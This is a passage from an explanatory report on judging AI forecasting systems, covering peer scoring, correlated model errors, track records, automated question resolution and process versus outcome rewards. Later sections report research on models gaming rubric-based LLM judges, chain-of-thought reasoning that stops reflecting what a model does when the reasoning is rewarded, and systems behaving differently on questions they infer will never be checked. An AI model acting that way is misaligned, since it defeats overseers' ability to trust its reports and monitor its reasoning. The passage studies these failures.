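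Qiu and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by deceiving if the other models and the experts are honest, which makes honesty an equilibrium. They also prove that no equilibrium gives a higher score. The proof requires shared starting beliefs, though the result holds approximately without them if the group of models and experts is large and varied. The proof doesn't cover models that deceive together. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when two or more of the models were deceptive. Deception worked less well against a much smaller expert, but the results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

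### When peers make the same mistakes

Models can produce this result without coordinating if they are wrong in the same way. The derivation of the proxy score assumed that the panel's errors were unrelated to the forecaster's. If they are related, the forecaster's expected loss falls by twice the covariance between them, so peer-based scoring rewards forecasters for sharing the panel's mistakes.

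Suppose the vaccine's true chance is 5% because of fast mutation. Four AI systems overlook the mutation and say 15%, while a fifth accounts for it and says 6%. If each system is scored by its squared distance from the median of the other four, the fifth gets a penalty of 0.0081 and the rest get none. If they are scored against the true chance instead, the fifth gets a penalty of 0.0001 and the others get 0.01. Peer scoring therefore ranks the best forecaster last, and a coherence check would not reveal the error because all five systems would pass it.

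Language models do share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and found that their errors correlated at .77 on average. This figure overstates how much error the models share, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome adds to every model's error at once. Even forecasters who knew the true chances would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 gives a rough idea of how much error was unavoidable. If surprising outcomes caused that much of the models' error, their remaining errors would correlate at about .5.

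A correlation of .5 is still high. By the formula used earlier for LLM judges, a panel of such models could never do better than two independent forecasters, however many models it included. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. In the proxy example, a bias of just over ten points was enough to reverse the ranking. These are old models, but newer ones may be no more independent, since more capable models tend to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors also overlap more between models from the same developer, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models make tightly correlated forecasts.

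Models can be wrong in different ways on multiple-choice tests, so these tests avoid the problem of surprising outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Scoring these models by agreement with the majority would have marked the best one down for many of its correct answers.

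Other kinds of forecasting models have this problem too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines an ensemble of epidemic forecasting models, many of which were near copies of each other. Averaging them improved accuracy by 34%. If their errors had been independent and unbiased, the improvement would have been 97%.

### What a more varied panel can repair

Choosing varied peers helps with errors that differ between them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program learned how much weight to give each of 15 models when combining their forecasts. A model's weight correlated at .48 with how independent its errors were, and hardly at all with its accuracy. The derivation gives a reason to favor independent errors when choosing a scoring panel too, because shared bias changes the expected ranking and noise doesn't. A mediocre forecaster with unusual errors may therefore be more useful on a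 panel than another copy of the best one.

Giving the peers different evidence can help too. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes experiments in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model. Models given different evidence were less likely to follow the group than models given the same evidence, and they made larger revisions to their forecasts. For the vaccine question, the ministry could give one system the trial data, another the history of earlier programmes and a third the research on the virus itself. At least one would then be likely to mention mutation.

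Variety can't remove a bias that every available forecaster shares. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and search the same news. If nobody has published the relevant fact about the virus, adding a tenth company's model won't supply it. Adding people may not be enough either, as the two COVID-19 teams showed.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two systems with the same evidence give the vaccine 15% and 45%, at least one of them is off by 15 points or more, and officials have a good reason to find out why they differ. If both give 15%, they may both be right or have made the same mistake. The ministry can estimate how often a panel's members are wrong together only from their forecasts on questions that have already been answered.

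## Carrying over a track record from questions that have been answered

Answered questions can also show how good a single system is. The ministry could give its AI system several hundred questions that resolve within a few months and score the results. Suppose the system gives a probability of 15% on 200 of them, and 31 of those events happen. That is close to the 30 expected under perfect calibration, so officials would have some reason to trust the 15% for the vaccine. In the ACE tournament, past accuracy was the best predictor of people's later accuracy.

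The record on the 200 answered questions applies to the vaccine question only if those questions resemble it, the system has similar information about both, and the system behaves the same way when it detects that no answer is coming.

A forecaster can have a good record on average and a bad one on the subject that matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas. The ministry should therefore look at the system's record on medical questions separately, even though a smaller set of questions gives a noisier score.

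Answered questions may also come with information that unanswered ones lack. ForecastBench's market questions include the current price from a prediction market or forecasting site. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. A system can do well on such questions by staying close to the price, but a ten-year vaccine question may not have one.

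The requirement about behaviour is the hardest to check. Developers can reward accuracy in training only on questions whose answers are known. On other questions, a system may do whatever else its training rewarded, such as sounding reasonable to the user. It can infer from a date ten years away that nobody will score the answer soon. Tournaments can't reveal this problem, because they score every question. The ministry could ask some short-term questions in two versions, stating in one that the answer will be scored next month and in the other that nobody will ever check it. If the probabilities differed, the record would be a poor guide to the vaccine forecast. A match would be reassuring only if the system had not guessed that both versions were tests.

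### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. The score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

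| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still did slightly better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate Metaculus contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held five of the Cup's top ten places in August.

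ForecastBench provides similar but less direct evidence. In July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, and the institute compares them by adjusting each Brier score for question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. This criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots forecast at the same time.

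These results are for particular systems, and the ministry may be using a different one. According to Metaculus, the best single bot in the spring tournament scored −4.5 against the professional team, so some of the bot team's success came from combining forecasts. Adding more bots didn't help, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.1. The leading bots are also specialised systems that run many searches and combine several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind them.

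### Writing and resolving questions automatically

A ministry that wants a track record for its own system needs many answered questions. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true Brier score advantage of 0.02 over the market, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01. Writing good questions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it.

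*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company FutureSearch. The researchers gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and the agents searched the web and wrote 14,073 questions about the coming three months. Other agents graded each question on whether better research would improve a forecast, whether the wording was clear, and whether an AI could later find the answer. The system kept only questions with the top grade on all three, and 1,499 remained after it removed duplicates. The whole process took six days.

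When the questions came due, three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent built on a different model, Opus 4.5, cast a deciding vote. Based on a manual check, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions could be resolved as written and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 92% can be resolved. However, expert forecasters who looked at 149 of the questions called 17% of them trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed.

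The agents had the most trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong. A news search can rule out an invasion, but not a routine entry in a government database. Many medical questions are about similarly obscure events, such as whether a company registered a trial by a certain date.

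More capable models did better on the questions, as they should if the questions test skill. Brier scores ranged from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 at 0.149. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 should be treated with some caution, because Gemini 3 Pro also resolved the questions. The check by hand found that the agents had resolved two of 100 questions the wrong way. If errors at that rate all favoured one model, they could shift an average Brier score by up to 0.02, more than the 0.015 gap between the two models.

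The 1,499 questions are also not all independent tests, since 121 are about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 are about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. Because most came from news articles, they cover current affairs much better than science. To get questions closer to the one it cares about, the ministry could start from medical journals and trial registries instead.

### Replaying past dates

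Researchers can avoid waiting by asking a model to forecast from an earlier date, using only information from before that date. This is difficult because the model's training data may include the outcome, and telling the model that today is 1 March doesn't remove what it learned about April. Search results can also reveal the answer, for example when a newspaper updates an old article but keeps the original date. WORLDREASONER guards against both problems by hiding later articles and discarding questions that opened before a model's training data ended.

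Even rare leaks matter when the differences between forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a replay in which a system called AIA Forecaster got a Brier score of 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If the system read 20 results for each question and the leaks were scattered at random, about 28% of questions would have had at least one leak. Leaks could account for the whole 0.003 lead if they revealed the answers to just 3% of the questions. The developers also ran a live test, where leaks are impossible, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

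A safer approach is to collect the research while the questions are still open and store it. Bosse and colleagues did this in October 2025, which let them run Gemini 3 Pro on the same material after its release later that year. Stored research can't contain the answer, so the only remaining danger is that the model's training data does.

The ministry most needs a record on ten-year forecasts, which replay cannot easily provide. Replaying a question from 2015 requires a model trained on nothing written in the ten years since, and current models have been trained on text from all of those years. Researchers could train a model only on older text, but it would be a different model from the one that produced the 15%, so its record would be little evidence of the original model's accuracy.

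### Checking a random sample

Some estimates have answers that are available now but expensive to find. Suppose the ministry's system has read the reports of 2,000 past vaccine trials and judged whether the patient data support each published conclusion. Specialists could settle any one case in a few days, but not all 2,000. The ministry picks 100 at random, and the specialists find that the system was wrong on 12. The estimated error rate for the whole set is 12%, with a 95% margin of error of

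1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.064,

or about six percentage points. Somewhere between about 110 and 370 of the 2,000 judgments are probably wrong. Halving the margin would take 400 checks. If the specialists had found no errors at all in the 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The same method works for probabilities, with the average Brier score in place of the error rate. If the scores in the sample had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 scores would have a margin of error of about 0.04.

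FutureSearch's figure of 95% comes from an audit of this kind. A professional forecaster resolved 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues put the error rate at 4.9% rather than 4% because their method in effect adds one imaginary mistake and one imaginary success to the sample. The interval around that estimate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or between 24 and 147 wrong answers in the full set. The checks took 13 minutes each, about 22 hours in all. Checking every question would have taken about 325 hours.

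A track record from a random sample has a large advantage over other kinds because every estimate had the same chance of selection, so nobody has to argue that the checked cases resemble the rest. If the ministry draws the sample after the system has made its estimates, the system also can't take more care over the cases that will be checked.

But the error rate is an average over the whole set, so it may not hold for each estimate in it. If most of the 12 mistakes concerned trials with fewer than 50 patients, 12% would understate the error rate for small trials and overstate it for large ones. The ministry could sample small trials separately if it relies on them heavily. The method also covers only estimates that someone can check now. No one can find out today whether a hepatitis C vaccine will exist in ten years, however much they spend, so the sample can't include that forecast.

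### From months to decades

Very few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score and old enough to have resolved. Open Philanthropy points out that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody reliably measures the quantity any more. The best evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

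In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had shown no short-range advantage. This gives some support for carrying a record forward, since it suggests that longer forecasts hold up better in subjects where forecasters have shown short-range skill. But the study covers only two subjects, which the researchers chose because they change slowly. They also warn that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters were rushed.

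They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, and found that one or two events could have overturned a result that took twenty-five years to obtain. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Short-range and long-range forecasts of the same event are linked by arithmetic. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is

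1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. Similarly, a 15% chance over ten years implies about 1.6% a year, or 3.2% over two. The ministry might therefore score its system on two-year forecasts for many vaccines and convert the results to ten years. This fails for vaccines because the annual chance isn't constant. A candidate in early trials has almost no chance of being licensed within two years and a much better chance in year seven. The system could build an excellent two-year record by always predicting "no", without learning anything about which candidates eventually succeed.

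Habits that help with short-range forecasts may even harm long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which is good advice for next month but perhaps not for the next decade. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will carry out the plan within three months almost always resolve "no". Over ten years, many of those plans will go ahead. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. An AI system tuned on short-range questions could easily carry that habit over to the vaccine.

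Forecasts of AI progress show how badly forecasting skill can transfer between subjects. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions have now resolved. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the AI progress that occurred on four tests, compared with 24.6% for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year.

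The 2022 tournament also compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes are by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The track records therefore don't favour the optimists or the pessimists. The result doesn't show whether accurate short-range forecasters are better at long range, because nobody knows which estimates for 2100 are right.

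No forecaster can yet have a track record of predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and estimates of the date are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of experts was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted only a year before. Because estimates can shift this much in a year, any forecast of the date should have wide margins.

Forecasters can build a record on nearer milestones in AI, but these are less varied than they look. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from a single programme run by the evaluation organisation METR. Someone who forecasts those results well may therefore understand METR's test rather than AI progress in general.

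Skill may also fail to carry over to conditional questions, such as how likely a vaccine would be if the ministry paid for the large trial. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and that it is preparing a new test using Freeciv, a strategy game. In the real world, nobody can observe what happens both with and without a given decision. In Freeciv, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's effect. A system that fails at this in a game should not be trusted with the ministry's question, though success would be only mildly reassuring.

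### Calibrating a process score

Resolved questions can also show how accurate forecasts with a given process score tend to be. The ministry can't tell from a grade of 9 out of 12 alone how wrong a forecast is likely to be. But suppose officials have 600 of the system's memos on questions that have since resolved. They grade the memos without looking at the outcomes and sort them by grade. If the lowest third have an average Brier score of 0.24, the middle third 0.17 and the top third 0.16, then a low grade is a sign of a less accurate forecast, but the difference between a middling grade and a high one hardly matters. Officials can then grade the vaccine memo and look up how accurate memos with similar grades were. The EQM weights apply the same idea to more patterns, using a regression.

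The ministry would be assuming that grades are related to accuracy in the same way on unanswered questions as on answered ones. Whether that is true depends partly on the kind of question. One EQM pattern, Timing, gives credit for discussing the time left before the deadline. When North Korea had 12 days to resume talks, the shortage of time was an excellent argument against it happening. The time left is much less useful for forecasting when the deadline is ten years away, so a weight fitted on questions with short deadlines would probably give the vaccine memo too much credit for discussing it.

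Corrections to the probabilities themselves have the same weakness. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. An official who knew this might reduce the 15% for the vaccine, but models that overestimated the chance of newsworthy events within three months could still be too pessimistic about slow scientific progress.

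A correction fitted to past questions can quickly go out of date. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) used ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to fit corrections to a system's probabilities, then applied them to questions from October 2025. The Brier score was 0.1846 without correction. A single correction for all questions worsened it slightly, to 0.1882, and separate corrections for each source of questions worsened it considerably, to 0.2004. The separate corrections had more opportunity to fit chance patterns in the 2024 data.

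Wang also tested a rule that uses features such as the amount of historical data to choose a forecasting method for each question. Across 16 sets of questions from 2025, the rule's average score improved from 0.1867 with its 2024 settings to 0.1839 when Wang updated the settings as answers came in. Neither experiment involved grades for reasoning, but anyone who fits a process score to old answers faces the same problem.

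The EQM weights from the ACE tournament held up better on the questions from 2025. But that result covers only rationales written by people, and the 2025 questions resolved within months. The ministry also can't refit the weights for ten-year questions, where it most needs to, because new answers take ten years to arrive.

The ministry could fit the score on questions that resolve within a month, then measure how much its correlation with accuracy falls on questions that take three months, a year and two years. If the correlation fell steadily from .20 to .05, officials should give the vaccine memo's grade almost no weight. If it stayed near .20, they could give the grade a little weight, as long as the system still writes its memos the way it did when the ministry fitted the score.

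## What happens when process scores are rewarded

A process score that tracks accuracy may stop doing so once someone rewards high scores. An analyst whose promotion depends on the score has a reason to raise it, and a developer can train an AI system to score higher. Better analysis would raise the score, but so would writing whatever graders like, which is often easier.

### Accountability for process or for outcomes

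People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability). In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) discuss which suits intelligence analysts, and note that ICD 203 leans towards process accountability.

The main argument for judging process is that outcomes depend heavily on luck. Analysts who expect blame for events nobody could foresee may stay close to the consensus, since an agency can't fire everyone, or they may insist that a failed forecast was merely early. People also game outcome measures. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, they manipulated the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, which hurt the company as a whole. An analyst could improve an accuracy score with as little effort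 by forecasting more easy questions.

Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which analysts try to convince superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world. It can also let managers punish dissent by calling unwelcome reports deficient. A record of accurate forecasts gives dissenters some protection.

Tetlock and Mellers also describe the choice with a standard economic model. An analyst's output is y = a + e, where a is effort and e is luck, and pay is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is a bonus rate. Pure process accountability sets b to zero, which analysts should prefer when luck matters a lot. The employer would like to reward effort but can't see it, so under the theory it should reward whatever measure correlates best with effort. But employers usually estimate a process score's correlation with effort before they start rewarding the score,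 and rewarding it may weaken the correlation.

Outcome accountability also works badly if it means assigning blame after each failure. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency misses an attack, issues more warnings, gets a reputation for false alarms and then issues fewer. The agency's mix of errors changes, but its analysts get no better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

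### A ten-month experiment

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared process and outcome accountability in the last season of the ACE tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to answer for process, for outcomes or for both equally. All took the same 90-minute training course and could forecast up to 137 questions over ten months.

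Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and including links in explanations. The other half came from readers' ratings of the explanations. Karvetski and colleagues later compared these ratings with EQM scores.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | How often readers revised their forecasts |
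|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcomes | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The group held accountable for outcomes was the most accurate, followed closely by the group held accountable for both process and outcomes. Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on questions from early in the season, but those in the process group did worse on later ones.

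Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers revised their forecasts more often after reading explanations from the process group. About 85% of all revisions improved accuracy, and the average improvement per revision was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation.

In all three groups, forecasters who said they used the guidelines more often were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. A habit can correlate with accuracy even when rewarding it is a poor way to get accurate forecasts.

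Feedback may explain part of the result. The outcome group received a Brier score whenever a question resolved, while the process group learned what had happened but saw its scores only after the season ended. The experiment doesn't show that process accountability is worse than none. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, but Chang and colleagues did not assign people to it at random from the same pool, and its members had no training.

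*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or where chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

AI developers face a similar choice in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They can base the reward only on the final answer (an answer-based reward) or on a grade for each step of the reasoning (a step-based reward).

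The best-known early comparisons of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers used mathematics. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two produced about equally many correct answers to school word problems, but that feedback on steps left fewer errors in the reasoning behind those answers. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained graders to pick correct solutions to harder problems from many candidates, and a grader trained on labels for each step did better than one trained only on final answers. Current models are far stronger, so these experiments are mainly of historical interest. Mathematics also suits step-based rewards unusually well, because a grader can check whether a step follows from the previous one, whereas no such check exists for a step like "the early trial is strong evidence".

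Forecasting has mostly used answer-based rewards. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions, using the negative Brier score as the reward. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a model of this size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

Even the choice of outcome score affects what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model with five scores. Training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score and discrimination, while training with a logarithmic score gave the best logarithmic score and calibration.

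Rewarding a model for its answers can damage its reasoning, because the reward favours arguments for whatever happened. If the model argues well for a 15% chance and the vaccine then appears, training will discourage the argument. This should average out across many questions, but the survey warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalise them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Training on the results alone led it to game the reward and write incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first had to train it on examples of complete arguments.

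*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding a reward for reasoning, graded by an LLM judge that has learned from experts' comparisons. As a simple precedent, it cites researchers who penalised a model for switching to Chinese while reasoning about questions in English.

Two experiments outside forecasting suggest such rewards can work. *TRACE* (2026) rewarded the structure of a model's arguments as well as correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy improved more than it did when the second reward was for length, including on science questions the model had not trained on. *GRACE* (2026) graded whether each step of a model's reasoning had support in the documents it was given. Training the smallest model for correct answers alone improved its answers but lowered its support score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for well-supported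 steps improved both. But these tasks have known answers, so researchers could check whether the extra reward helped.

### How models learn to please a judge

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers give an LLM judge a rubric for each question. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of three leading models not used in training.

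At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members judged unmet. They also had judges without a rubric compare the trained model's responses with the original model's on a seven-point scale.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
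| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

When the model was trained with the strong judge, the panel's rubric scores rose along with the judge's, so the model did learn to meet more of the criteria. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

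The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited points that the response had only implied, and accepted material that was on topic but not what the criterion required. For example, if a criterion required the vaccine memo to name the early trial and disclose who paid for it, a judge might give full credit for the name alone. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

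Even a perfect judge would not have solved the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the responses more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

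Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts and caveats that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Most of the tradecraft standards also cover what a report should contain, such as sources, alternatives or a statement of uncertainty. A system trained to satisfy them could write longer memos with more alternatives and caveats, and still overlook the virus's fast mutation.

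The panel also consisted of language models, which may have shared some of the training judges' mistakes, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with other models and a different outside judge. In its main medical run, the score from the outside judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%.

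*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias in a process score includes any extra credit for long answers or for responses that praise themselves. Before training, responses may differ little in how much they gain from this bias, so the score can still track quality. Training raises whatever part of the score is easiest to raise, which may be the part that comes from bias.

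### When the written reasoning is itself rewarded

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to catch misbehaviour. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and rewarding the text can make it stop doing so.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the answer. Suppose developers reward the vaccine system for a low Brier score but penalise reasoning that relies on a prediction market's price. Copying the price is a good way to get a low Brier score, so the system can do best by copying it and writing about something else in its reasoning. A rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters would not cause this problem, because the system could follow it and still admit to copying. Rewarding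 correct arithmetic could even help, since getting the steps right tends to improve the answer.

In the experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning much less useful for monitoring, but the other kinds of reward did not. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train for, because models strongly tend to write down the steps they use. This may explain why some earlier studies found no damage.

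Developers have also tried to reward honest reasoning directly, with poor results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that training image-interpreting models for accuracy made their reasoning less faithful. Giving credit only when the reasoning also supported the correct answer kept reasoning and answer consistent, but the models learned shortcuts. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when changing its reasoning changed what it did, and found no improvement in faithfulness. One likely reason is that a model can earn this reward by responding to whether reasoning is present, regardless of its content. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that no current method reliably makes reasoning more faithful.

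OpenAI therefore has a policy of not grading its models' chain of thought (CoT) during training. But *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company accidentally broke this policy for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are hard to measure. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, replies in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence is also compatible with serious damage.

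The policy allows grading the finished memo, which is part of the answer. But a system trained to write good memos may learn to present an argument that graders like instead of the reasoning it used to reach its estimate, and officials who see only the memo couldn't tell the difference.

### Choosing the best of 100 forecasts

The ministry could reward a score without training anything, by using it to choose among forecasts. Suppose officials have 100 independent forecasts on the vaccine question and adopt the one with the highest EQM score. In the main study by Karvetski and colleagues, that score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

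The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the score and accuracy are jointly normal, each standard deviation of score adds .19 standard deviations of expected accuracy. The expected gain over a random choice is therefore

2.5 × .19 = 0.48 standard deviations.

The chosen forecast would be more accurate than a randomly chosen one about 63% of the time. Choosing with a score that tracked accuracy perfectly would gain the full 2.5 standard deviations. Choosing from only ten forecasts would gain 0.29 standard deviations, so collecting the other 90 adds little.

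The gain shrinks if the score mainly identifies weak forecasts, as the EQM score does. In an extreme case, the lowest-scoring ninth of forecasts are less accurate and the rest are equally good on average. For the correlation still to be .19, that ninth has to be about one standard deviation less accurate than the rest. Choosing the top-scoring forecast avoids the bad group, but a random choice also avoids it eight times in nine, so the gain is only 0.11 standard deviations, less than a quarter as much for the same correlation.

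Suppose the score and accuracy are jointly normal again, but ten of the 100 writers learn what the score rewards and raise their scores by two standard deviations without changing their forecasts. One of the ten will have the top score about 94% of the time. If the ten are as accurate as everyone else, the expected gain falls from 0.48 to about 0.3 standard deviations. If they are half a standard deviation less accurate, perhaps because weaker forecasters have more reason to game the score, the top-scoring forecast will on average be about 0.1 standard deviations less accurate than one chosen at random.

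### Countermeasures

Keeping the rubric secret is the easiest defence. Chang and colleagues told forecasters roughly how the process score worked, but not which habits it counted or the formula, and the process group still did worst. Secrecy may have limited deliberate gaming, but it did not make the score a good target. It offers even less protection in AI training, where a model can discover by trial and error what is rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues' model never saw the rubrics during training, yet it still learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

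The comparison of the two training judges showed that a stronger judge helps more, but it also costs more to run. The outside judge in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge, so it was too expensive to use for grading every response.

Developers can also keep changing the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the model's score. The table shows the outside judge's scores for their largest model.

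| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score during training, full rubric | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Late in training, full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Late in training, about 30% removed | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| Late in training, about 50% removed | 30.1% | 57.4% |

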